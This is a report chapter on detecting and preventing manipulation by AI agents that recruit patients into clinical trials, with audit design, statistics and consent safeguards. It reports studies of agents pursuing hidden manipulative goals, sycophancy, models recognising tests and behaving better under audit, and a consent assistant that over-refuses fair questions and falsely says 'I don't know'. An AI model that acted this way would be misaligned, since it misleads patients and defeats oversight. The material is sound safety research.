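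Trust probably makes patients easier to steer than shoppers, who half expect a sales pitch. A patient who thinks their clinic is calling expects advice. Slanted descriptions might therefore work at least as well in trial recruitment as in sales, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two.

Prior review protects trial participants but rarely protects customers. An ethics committee has to approve a trial and its recruitment materials, while a company can usually change its sales agent's instructions without outside approval. Review should also exclude the worst trials, much as the book catalogue included only popular titles. Ordinary markets include products that nobody should buy, and people steered towards one might regret it far more often than the book buyers did.

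The size of the steering effect doesn't apply to the decision to join a trial, because everyone in the book experiment was going to choose a book and the chatbot influenced only which one. Ana can turn down every trial, so the donation and petition experiments are a better guide to whether an agent could get her to act at all. The book experiment also found that the operator's instruction mattered much more than the chat format, and that people who were being steered felt well served. Nothing specific to books explains these two findings, so they probably do apply to recruiting agents.

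Recruitment closely matches the book experiment when a firm has several migraine trials open at once and sponsors pay it different amounts for each participant. If Ana has already decided to join one of these trials but hasn't chosen which, the agent could warmly describe the one that pays the firm most and give the others half a line each, and she would probably be grateful for the help.

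## Detecting manipulation in recruitment conversations

If Ana is grateful to the agent that steered her, she won't complain, so someone else has to detect the steering. An investigator can ask her about the call, read the transcript, inspect the agent's instructions and training, or measure what callers understand and do afterwards, but each of these methods gives incomplete evidence.

### What the person notices

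People can report open pressure. Asking callers whether anything made it hard to say no takes little effort, and several similar complaints are a good reason to read the transcripts.

But callers rarely spot a hidden aim. The bookseller's chatbot tried to persuade readers, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model argued for one side, yet people rated it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective. The average was still 3.5 when the system prompt included instructions to use manipulative tactics.

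People may not discover an AI agent's aim even after a month of conversation. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) studied 22 adults who chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day, which had a goal for each conversation. Participants learned about these goals only when the researchers revealed them in interviews afterwards. They did notice Day's manner. Some felt "pushed" when it kept probing a subject, and a sudden change of topic made it seem to be taking over.

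People seem slow to question an agent's motives even after a warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), people sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. After the agent's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative, and labels on the suspect replies. These participants disputed what the agent had said in 28.4% of their messages but challenged its motives in only 4.6%. The count includes messages they sent before the warning, which explains some of the trust but not why they disputed content so much more often than motives. Ana might likewise question whether the nausea is really rare without asking why the agent is trying to recruit her.

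Satisfaction surveys are an even worse guide. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people on spoken conversations about feminism. The AI was sycophantic in nearly all of the conversations. Its sycophancy affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved, so an operator that surveys its callers may mostly learn how pleasant its agent is. Ana also can't report in a survey that the agent didn't mention the placebo, because she has never heard of it.

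### What the transcript shows

A rater normally gets a list of manipulation tactics with definitions and examples, reads the conversation and marks the tactics that appear. Akbulut and colleagues used eight: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, making people doubt their sources of information, and making them doubt their own perception. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10 in *CogManip*, including fabrication, false claims of authority and encouraging dependence. An AI classifier can do the same job. It is usually a language model that receives the definitions and the transcript and returns labels.

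Raw agreement between raters can be misleading. If nearly all calls are clean, two raters who mark every call as clean will agree perfectly without having read anything. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, an AI judge and human raters agreed on 86.7% of labels. They would have agreed on about 54% by chance, so κ = (0.867 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.71. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure of agreement, can be read in much the same way.

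How well raters agree depends heavily on what they have to judge. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, using six narrow categories such as ignoring the user's wish to leave. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, asked raters for broader judgements. In their experiment, 1,035 people sought everyday advice from GPT-4o. The model had a hidden goal in four of the experiment's six versions, harmful in some and benign in others. Two trained raters labelled a sample of the conversations.

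| What raters judged | Humans with each other | AI with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Farewell replies, in six narrow categories (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*) | 0.91 to 1.00 | |
| Whether a reply broke one specific rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| How far the agent pursued a hidden goal (Shen and colleagues) | 0.80 | |
| How manipulative a conversation was (Shen and colleagues) | 0.61 | |
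| Which tactic a reply used (Shen and colleagues) | 0.47 | |
| Tactics and hidden goals in single replies (Smith and colleagues) | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

The samples were small, and Shen's raters judged only 17 whole conversations, but the pattern makes sense. Two people can easily agree on whether an agent ignored a goodbye. Judging whether the agent was manipulative requires a theory of what is wrong with the influence, and philosophers don't share one. *MentalManip* (2024), an earlier project in which three students labelled each dialogue, also describes the judgement as very subjective.

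A classifier's reported accuracy depends on how hard the test examples are. Akbulut and colleagues' AI judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on borderline ones. When the researchers asked experts to label a few of the borderline replies, the experts agreed slightly with the AI (alpha 0.15) and not at all with laypeople (alpha −0.05). With so little agreement among humans, it's hard to say what the correct labels for these replies would be.

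### Can a transcript predict who will change their mind?

Even correct labels don't show whether a tactic worked. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion on all 1,035 transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

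Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that people moved less towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, perhaps because people recognise a guilt trip and resist it. An operator that removed only the tactics that look worst in a transcript might end up with a more persuasive agent.

Asking AI models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models estimated each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. Correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores mostly didn't help.

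That is useful for research but weak evidence about any one call. Someone who guessed the average change for everybody would typically be off by about 22 points (the standard deviation of the actual changes), and the best model was off by about 20 (its root-mean-square error). Averages over many calls would be more reliable, as long as the model's errors were the same for every agent being compared. One of the four models didn't meet that condition, because it overestimated the change more when the agent had a harmful goal. A model that predicts beliefs could also miss an agent that books Ana a visit without changing what she thinks, as the petition chatbots could.

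### A true account that leaves out the placebo

Suppose the agent tells Ana that the pill is meant for people with frequent migraines, that she'll see the study team eight times in six months, that 90 of every 100 people had no nausea bad enough to make them stop, and that she can leave whenever she likes. A fact-checker who checks each statement separately will find all four true. A rater using the eight-tactic list will also find nothing, because omission isn't on it. Ana will still think she is going to get the pill, because the agent didn't tell her that she might not.

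*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one that the evidence and context support, whether or not its individual statements are true. By that definition, judging the call requires the trial protocol as well as the transcript.

An AI checker may miss a misleading omission even when it has both documents. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models on news previews that were misleading because of what they omitted. The models often missed the problem because they failed to compare the preview with its full context. Training for this task helped, and a small model trained this way matched or outperformed one almost 30 times its size.

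A simpler remedy is for the checker to take each important fact in the protocol and ask whether the call mentioned it, rather than ask whether each sentence in the call is true. Raters can answer a narrow question, such as whether the call mentioned nausea, much more consistently than a vague one about manipulation. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news articles into eight types, several of which suggest what to look for in a call: missing background, missing comparisons, missing consequences and playing down how serious a risk is.

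### Most alarms would be false

Detectors can also produce mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 conversations and manipulates the caller in 2% of them. A detector that catches 80% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 160 manipulative conversations and 490 non-manipulative ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

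| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not manipulative | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, about one in four, are genuine, and the detector misses 40 manipulated callers. These rates are invented, and a real detector would probably do worse, given how badly AI judges did on borderline cases.

An investigator could still use the detector as a filter, reading 650 transcripts instead of 10,000. But one flagged call would not be fair grounds for disciplining an operator, and it would be reckless to assume that an unflagged call was fine.

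The overall number of alarms also carries information. If the error rates are known, the share of manipulative conversations is:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

This estimate is fragile. If the real false-alarm rate were 6%, an agent that manipulated nobody would appear to manipulate 1.3% of its callers.

A much larger share of alarms are correct when manipulation is common. If a change to the system prompt led the agent to manipulate 20% of callers, the same detector would raise 1,600 true alarms and 400 false ones. Classifiers are therefore better suited to detecting a prompt that causes widespread manipulation than to finding rare manipulative conversations.

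### What the instructions and training show

Raters may find it hard to tell from a transcript whether an agent that mentions a booking three times is applying pressure or just being helpful. An instruction in the system prompt such as "do not end the call without a booking" removes much of the doubt.

Smith and colleagues first tried to label manipulation from the text of the replies, but gave up because the labels were so unreliable. They then made the agent choose and record a tactic and a hidden goal before each reply, and labeled the reply from that record. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright. A commercial agent won't usually be built to keep such a record.

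Yue and colleagues found that giving an AI assistant a goal in its prompt can make it more manipulative, though the effect depends on the model. They ran four-turn conversations between AI assistants and simulated users, then changed the instructions for two of the models. In one version, they told the assistant to prioritise an outcome, such as steering the user towards a particular option or keeping them talking. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the average score for encouraging dependence by 0.70 points and for emotional blackmail by 0.36. Telling it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered the same scores by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated users resisted.

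An operator that switches models should therefore repeat its checks, even if the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 also fabricated slightly less when it had an outcome to pursue, so an auditor who looked only for lies would have concluded that the added goal made the agent more honest.

An agent may manipulate people even if its prompt looks harmless. When Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal but told it not to deceive, 8.8% of its replies in the policy experiments still contained at least one of the eight manipulative tactics, compared with 30.3% when they told it to use them. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, even a model with no assigned position moved people's opinions in one direction, presumably because of leanings it had acquired in training.

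Training matters most when the operator does some of its own. If software has learned to pick whichever reply leads to the most bookings, the prompt could be blameless and the agent still pushy. An investigator should therefore ask for more than the current prompt:

- every version of the prompt, with the dates it was live
- the documents the agent could consult, and any the operator removed
- the measure the operator used to choose between prompts, models or replies
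- any sales or enrolment targets for the staff who wrote them

Whether an outsider can demand these records is a legal question.

### What outcomes show

Outcome checks compare people who talked to the operator's agent with people randomly assigned to a neutral one, so no one has to define manipulation.

The simplest outcome to measure is understanding. Before anyone agrees to anything, both groups answer open questions such as "How will the researchers decide which pill you get?" If the operator's group does worse, its agent is hiding information or making it unclear. Equal scores don't rule out pressure or guilt trips, but checking whether callers still respond to risk, using the influence-by-risk formula, can catch some of these tactics.

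Regret is harder to measure, because learning about a hidden aim can make people think worse of the whole conversation. When Smith and colleagues revealed the agent's goal, people rated its advice lower, including those the interface had already warned. Their trust in AI assistants in general also fell on most measures. If Ana changes her mind after a debriefing, she may have learned something that matters to her decision, or she may just resent the agent.

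Researchers would separate these reactions in two stages. After the call but before enrolment, they would give both groups the same full, neutral description of the trial and let them reconsider. They would then reveal each agent's instructions and ask again. If many more people withdraw at the first stage after talking to the operator's agent than after talking to the neutral one, the original decisions depended on a slanted account. Withdrawals at the second stage show how many people object to having been steered, even when they have the facts.

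Some influence is good, and an outcome check needs a way to recognise it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI's influence with that of a process most people would accept as fair. It uses deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens receive balanced materials, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. When 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals from these polls with AI models, their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of the poll participants.

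Recruitment could have a similar benchmark. Researchers could give one group of eligible patients balanced materials, an independent adviser and a week to think, and measure how many join. If 20% of that group joined and 45% of the agent's callers did, the operator would need to explain the difference. Matching rates wouldn't rule out manipulation, because the agent could reach the same total by persuading the wrong people. Hewitt and colleagues accept that two processes can produce similar changes in quite different ways, and in their data the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans while the AI conversations didn't.

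Outcomes describe groups. They can show that an agent misleads callers on average, but they can't tell Ana whether it misled her.

### An audit with scripted callers

An auditor can test an agent before it speaks to any patients. The audit below measures omissions, which are easier to score than manipulation.

1. *List the material facts.* Someone independent of the operator reads the protocol and safety reports and lists what every caller should hear. For Ana's trial, that includes the placebo, random assignment, the nausea, the eight visits and the right to leave.
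2. *Script the prospects.* One asks about side effects, one only about parking, and one says "So they'll give me whichever pill suits me?" Another hesitates, and another says no. Each has a set opening and set answers to likely questions.
3. *Assign the prompt at random.* For each call, chance decides whether the agent runs on the operator's real prompt or a neutral one, which tells it to explain the trial and answer questions without trying to get a booking. The model, documents and settings stay the same, and both prompts face every script equally often.
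4. *Score the transcripts blind.* Two raters, who don't know which prompt the agent had, mark whether it stated each fact before asking for agreement.
5. *Compare the omission rates.* The auditor reports the rate for each prompt and the difference between them, with a confidence interval.

The auditor should choose one main result in advance, such as the share of calls that leave out the nausea. Testing all eight facts on the list at the usual 5% significance threshold would give about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive, if the facts varied independently.

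How many calls the audit needs depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose the neutral prompt leaves out the nausea in 5% of calls and the operator's prompt in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two omission rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 conversations per arm.

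If the audit found the omission in 22 of 430 neutral calls and 43 of 430 calls with the operator's prompt, the difference would be 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 8.4). Larger differences take far fewer calls to detect. Telling 5% from 20% would take about 72 calls per arm, but telling 5% from 7% would take about 2,200 per arm.

With a text agent, 860 conversations are easy to run but tedious to score. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which labelled manipulation in dialogues, advised its raters to label no more than 20 samples a day to avoid fatigue. At that pace, each of the two raters would need 43 days. Checking for a few named facts is quicker, and an AI judge could make the first pass. Humans would then check the conversations where it found an omission and a random sample of the rest.

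The formula also assumes that the calls are independent. If the agent responds to a given script almost identically every time, 430 calls using only five scripts provide much less information than calls from 430 different callers would, so the auditor should vary the scripts as widely as possible.

The absolute omission rates matter as much as the difference between prompts. If the agent fails to mention nausea in 30% of calls under both prompts, the difference is zero and the operator's instructions aren't to blame, but those callers still don't hear about it.

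### Simulated callers and models that notice the test

Having an AI model play the prospect makes large audits affordable, but the model's decision to join is poor evidence of what real people would do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs after every message from an AI persuader. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then partly reverted. Ordinary language models playing the same role didn't update their beliefs the way people did. An AI judge scored the models' conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 81.3 for a simulator with an explicit network of linked beliefs.

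The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuaders ranked as most effective. An operator that used simulated prospects to identify its least persuasive agent could therefore pick the wrong one.

The audit avoids this problem by scoring what the agent says, regardless of what the simulated caller decides. However, what the agent says depends partly on what the caller says. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose from 8.8% to 22.3% under the covert-goal prompt. So simulated callers can make an agent look more manipulative than it is. They could also make it look less manipulative, for example by never sounding tired or frightened.

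Text also leaves out tone of voice, which Yue and colleagues point out, in discussing their own test, can convey emotional pressure. A disappointed pause after Ana says no would be very effective and wouldn't appear in a transcript, so raters of phone calls should listen to at least some recordings.

The agent may behave well because it can tell that it's being tested. Recent models sometimes recognise tests, and scripted callers give them plenty of clues, such as tidy sentences and the same hesitation in every tenth call. An operator could also cheat by switching to a gentler prompt for calls from the auditor's numbers.

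Auditors can make test calls harder for the agent to recognise by using human actors for some of them, rewording the scripts and spreading the calls over several weeks among the agent's ordinary traffic. They should also apply the same checklist to a random sample of real calls. If the agent mentions nausea in 95% of test calls but only 80% of real ones, it may be recognising the tests. Real callers may also hang up sooner, so auditors should first compare only the calls that reached a request to book.

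## Safeguards before and at the moment of consent

An audit can show that an agent often fails to mention the nausea, but it can't help Ana if she gets one of those calls. She needs protection during her own conversation and between the call and her signature. How well these safeguards protect her depends on how they are implemented, because an operator can nominally adopt nearly all of them and lose very little of its influence.

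### Telling people what the agent is for

The easiest safeguard to implement is a notice at the start. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested two kinds of notice in late July 2026, a week before an EU rule began requiring that people know when they are talking to an AI.

In one experiment, 1,500 UK adults chatted with an AI model that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". The model's prompt, taken from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructed it to persuade people with facts and hide that it was doing so. The groups differed only in the notice they saw, and one group saw none. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner during it. The third group's card added an intent disclosure, which tells people what an agent is trying to get them to do and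 how it has been instructed. This disclosure warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the policy, quoted the instructions and revealed the order to hide the goal.

The AI label made no difference, but the intent disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect. The table shows these results alongside those for the sponsor label in the bookseller experiment.

| Notice | What people learned from it | Effect without the notice | Effect with it |
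|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | They were talking to an AI | 12.6 points of opinion change | 13.1 |
| Intent disclosure | The AI's goal, method and instructions | 12.6 points of opinion change | 6.3 |
| Sponsor label and warning | Which books had a sponsor, and that the chatbot would promote some | 34.4 points more sponsored choices than with a neutral chatbot | 28.7 |

The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The intent disclosure did add new information, and people who saw it argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. However, they didn't cut the conversation short, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice.

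It's harder to explain why the sponsor label removed only about a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The confidence interval just excludes a reduction of half. The label revealed some of the chatbot's intent, but shoppers never saw its instructions and weren't told that it would describe the other books grudgingly. After the researchers explained the experiment, shoppers who had seen the label gave up their books about as often as those who hadn't, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the label. Shoppers may also have had less reason to resist, since a sponsored book can still be a good one. Putting the bookseller's instructions on a card would help show which explanation is right.

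An intent disclosure for Ana could be two sentences: "I'm calling for the company that makes this drug. It has told me to try to book you a visit before we hang up." This may help less than the experiment suggests, for three reasons. Part of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, and an honest operator would have no such orders to disclose. The experiment measured opinions, and the petition studies suggest that actions can change separately. People may also get used to such disclosures and stop noticing them.

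Less persuasion also doesn't mean better decisions. The chatbot used facts to persuade, and a suspicious listener may discount true claims along with false ones. Some people who already distrust medical research might turn down a trial they would have wanted to join.

Disclosing intent also hurts the operator, because people who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. That gives operators a motive to weaken the notice to something like "I'm here to help you explore whether this study is right for you", which states a goal but conceals the target. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Anyone who has the system prompt can easily check a disclosure against it.

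### Fifteen minutes of training

Another approach is to prepare people before they meet any agent. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a 15-minute game in which the player plays a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that people would rate highest. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotion and personal details to persuade.

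The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the game or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then met an agent that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without a good reason, or recommended hotels with some marked as "Featured". The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the game (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). If half of untrained people would agree to something, this reduction would lower the share to about 37%.

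The true effect could therefore be large or close to nothing. No real money changed hands. Everyone also met the agent soon after the training, so we don't know whether the effect would last until a recruiter rang months later. Fan and colleagues found that the game reduced persuasion both by the agent with no good reason to ask and by the charity. Training may just make people refuse requests more often, and Ana could then turn down a trial that she would have been glad to join.

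It's also unclear why the game worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about AI, but their scores didn't predict whether the agent persuaded them. An operator therefore can't use such a questionnaire to show that its callers can resist persuasion.

Training takes each person 15 minutes, and it will mostly reach people who have the time and are comfortable online. An operator could claim credit for it by texting a link that hardly anyone opens. Schools, libraries or patient groups are better placed to offer it, because they don't need the player to agree to anything afterwards.

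### What the agent may say

The operator can restrict the agent itself during the call. Each of the five common restrictions has a drawback and is easy to circumvent.

| Rule | Main cost | Whom it may fail | How to comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | Perhaps fewer bookings | People who need encouragement to ask anything | Write a neutral prompt, then keep whichever model books the most visits |
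| Approved content | Staff time to write and update it | People with a question nobody foresaw | Approve answers that leave out the worrying safety report |
| Mandatory risk statements | A longer call | People who struggle to take in a list by ear | Hurry through the list, then add that nearly everyone is fine |
| Limits on message length | More turns to cover the same ground | People who want detail | Send one long argument as six short messages |
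| No advice on whether to join | Less help with the decision | People with nobody else to ask | Decline to advise, then mention how many others have signed up |

Neutral instructions seem to give the most protection for the effort. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the bookseller's chatbot barely influenced choices when it wasn't told to persuade, even though it still showed the sponsored book first. It also described sponsored and other books almost identically on all seven measures of language. The researchers suggest going further and separating the system that recommends products from the seller's commercial goals.

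For trial recruitment, TU Braunschweig reports that the study with the three ChatGPT consent texts calls for neutrality by default, a ban on recruitment-oriented framing in prompts, and independent scrutiny of how operators tune their models. This scrutiny would close the loophole in the table's first row.

Someone still has to decide what counts as neutral. In a phase I cancer trial, where tumours respond in roughly one patient in eight, giving benefits and risks equal time could make the benefits sound much more likely than they are. The instructions should call for the actual numbers, where researchers have them.

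Approved content addresses a different problem, that models make things up. Knapen and colleagues report that when GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials, its errors came when it went beyond the source text. Dababneh and colleagues cite a study in which 37% of the references ChatGPT gave patients were fabricated. Newer models probably do better, but Ana can't check a reference over the phone. The strictest remedy is a fixed script, which people don't necessarily mind. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* describes a scripted consent chatbot whose users liked that it was easy to use and let them set the pace.

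British finance has long used mandatory risk statements. The standard warning that "capital is at risk" had become "wallpaper", according to Waystone's *The FCA's new financial promotions regime for high-risk investments*, which describes research by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Under the FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*, sellers of risky investments must now use blunter wording and may not offer incentives to invest. Sellers of cryptoassets such as Bitcoin must also show new customers a warning that addresses them by name.

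The regulator then visited a sample of crypto sellers to check how they applied the rules. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes one seller that put the warning on its own page and the choice to continue or leave on the next. Others worded the warning so that it encouraged people to continue. On a phone call, the agent could do the equivalent of showing a separate page by reading a fixed statement and pausing for questions before mentioning booking. The statement could include the short explanation of why trials exist, which reduced therapeutic misconception.

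AI seems to persuade by making many claims, and limiting the length of its messages reduces how many it can make, but short messages can also leave people less informed. Dababneh and colleagues describe patient information from ChatGPT that became 44% more readable but 12% worse in quality when the model simplified it. A length limit therefore needs to come with a list of facts that the agent must cover.

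### RESPECT and the price of refusing

An agent that must not advise people on whether to join has to recognise when someone is asking for advice. *RESPECT*, the Stanford consent assistant, is the most developed attempt at this. Its team started with the consent form for a low-risk study of cognitive training and wrote 36 questions and answers from it. When someone asks a question, the system goes through three steps:

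1. A filter estimates whether the consent form can answer the question. If not, the system apologises, says it doesn't know and refers the person to the study team.
2. If the question passes, the system finds the three most similar questions in its collection and retrieves their answers.
3. A language model writes a reply from those answers.

The team measured *appropriate refusal*, the share of 100 unsuitable questions that the system declined, and *utility*, the share of 36 fair questions that it answered. The unsuitable questions included trick questions, questions outside the form and any about the decision itself. A stricter filter raises appropriate refusal but lowers utility. The refusal-utility curve plots the two against each other for every filter setting. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for one that refuses at random, and RESPECT scored 0.81.

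| System | Appropriate refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| RESPECT without the filter | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Language model with the whole consent form in its prompt | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Answers retrieved at random | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The last row shows why refusals alone are a bad measure of safety, since a system that answers almost nothing will refuse nearly every bad question. In the second row, RESPECT refused 14% of fair questions even with the filter off, which suggests that no filter setting would let it answer all of them.

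Whether RESPECT's caution is justified depends on how often people ask unsuitable questions. If ten of every 100 questions were unsuitable, RESPECT would answer 0.3 of them on average and the directly prompted model would answer one, so RESPECT would prevent 0.7 bad answers. It would also turn away about 28 of the 90 fair questions, while the other model would turn away none. A bad answer would therefore have to do about 40 times as much harm as an unanswered fair question for RESPECT to be the better choice. If half of the questions were unsuitable, a bad answer would have to do only about four times as much harm.

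The team suggests that riskier studies may justify more refusals to answer. That holds for questions such as "Will I be all right?", where a reassuring answer could do serious harm. But leaving a question about side effects unanswered also does more harm in a dangerous trial, so higher risk can be a reason to answer as well as to refuse. An operator could also set the filter so strictly that the agent declines awkward questions about risk, and present this as a safety measure.

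RESPECT's rule against discussing the decision is also very broad, because it covers any question about deciding. An agent that works for the sponsor should refuse to answer "Should I join?", but the rule also excludes "What reasons do people have for saying no?", a request for information that Ana badly needs. The standard refusal, "I don't know", is untrue when the system has declined to answer, and it refers people to the study team, which also wants participants. It would be better for the agent to explain that it can't advise Ana because it works for the trial, and to give her the number of someone who doesn't work for it.

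The fair questions in the test were rewordings of the originals, some with misspellings and slang. RESPECT may therefore turn away the people whose writing is least like a consent form. The team acknowledges that how real participants would fare is still unknown.

### A test that people can't pass by guessing

Before Ana signs anything, someone should check what she has understood. A comprehension test works as a gate if nobody can enrol without passing it. The chance of passing by luck depends on the kind of question. If the pass mark is at least four out of five and each guess is right with probability *p*, the chance is:

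5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With four options per question, *p* is 0.25 and the chance is 1.6%. With true-or-false questions, *p* is 0.5 and the chance is 19%.

| | True or false | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, one attempt | 19% | 1.6% |
| Knows nothing, up to three attempts with new questions | 46% | 4.6% |
| Knows three answers and guesses two, one attempt | 75% | 44% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because it describes a more typical participant. If Ana knew that she could leave, that there were eight visits and that the pill could cause nausea, but knew nothing about the placebo or the random assignment, she would still have a 44% chance of passing the harder version of the test. The remedy is to require correct answers to certain questions. If she had to get both the placebo and the randomisation questions right, her chance of passing by guessing would fall to about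 6%.

Asking more questions also makes it harder to pass by guessing. The study *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* used 12 true-or-false questions. With a pass mark of ten, someone who guessed every answer would pass about 2% of the time.

Requiring people to pass a comprehension test before they enroll also excludes some of them. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026), 884 people who had just agreed online to join a heart-health study at Duke University answered seven questions about consent. The researchers counted five or more correct answers as adequate, and 86.4% of people met that standard. They didn't require people to pass, but if they had, the test would have excluded 120 people, or about one in seven. Across the study's four groups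 combined, it would have excluded 19% of Black participants and 11% of White participants. Videos of about 13 minutes, designed particularly for under-represented groups, didn't improve scores.

People who fail questions about the trial should get a better explanation and another attempt rather than be excluded. Staff should also check which questions people fail, since a badly worded question can keep out people who understand the trial.

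### Why the recruiting agent must not coach or mark

An agent that can book Ana a visit only if she passes the comprehension test should have no role in that test. It could tell her the answers just beforehand, or accept "I think the doctors sort that out" as a correct account of randomisation. An operator that keeps whichever version of the agent books the most visits will tend to keep the one that coaches best and marks most generously.

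Crypto sellers have the same conflict of interest, because UK rules require them to test whether customers understand the risks before selling to them. The FCA found flaws that made many of these tests poor measures of understanding. Some had absurd wrong answers. In others, the longest answer was always correct, or "all of the above" was correct wherever it appeared. Some firms gave customers points for claiming to know a lot. Others drew questions at random from a bank, so a customer could pass without being asked about an important risk.

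If two of the four answers to each question are obviously silly, someone guessing between the other two has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and the chance of passing by luck goes back up to 19%.

To discourage coaching, UK sellers of high-risk investments may not tell customers which answers made them fail the test, and customers who fail twice must wait 24 hours before trying again, according to Capital Law's *New rules on financial promotion of high-risk investments*. These rules suit a test meant to keep unsuitable people out, but a consent test should also correct mistakes, so Ana should be told what she got wrong. Someone other than the recruiting agent should explain it and then ask her about the same fact in a different way.

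An AI system could do some of the comprehension testing. Knapen and colleagues report that GPT-4's comprehension questions about cancer trials agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time. An AI system that marks people's answers would need its own instructions and an answer key written by someone independent of the operator's recruitment team, and it would have to have no access to the booking system.

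Teach-back is a more demanding check, in which the person explains the trial in their own words and the listener corrects any mistakes and asks again. It makes guessing almost impossible and can expose errors that no quiz covers, such as Ana's idea that the researchers chose the pill to suit her. Since open questions tend to reveal lower understanding, teach-back would probably catch people who pass a quiz without understanding the trial. It takes staff time and is hardest for people who are shy, have trouble speaking or are using a second language, so they should be able to answer in whatever language and form they like. It is easy to see from a transcript when the agent has supplied the explanation itself, for example by asking "So you understand that it's decided by chance, yes?" and accepting Ana's "yes" as an answer.

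### A day to think

A waiting period between the explanation and the request to agree removes false urgency and gives people time to talk to their family or their own doctor.

A day probably isn't long enough for the persuasion to wear off, since some of AI's effect on opinions can last for a month. How Ana uses the day matters more, so she should have a written summary to show people and the phone number of someone outside the trial who can answer questions.

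UK crypto sellers must make new customers wait at least 24 hours before showing them an offer they can accept. All the firms in the FCA's sample had built in the delay, but several didn't give customers a clear option to leave at the end of it, or made leaving less prominent than continuing. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without explaining the withdrawal fee. The equivalent in a trial would be to "reserve" a place for Ana and book her transport, so that she feels she is letting people down if she says no the next day.

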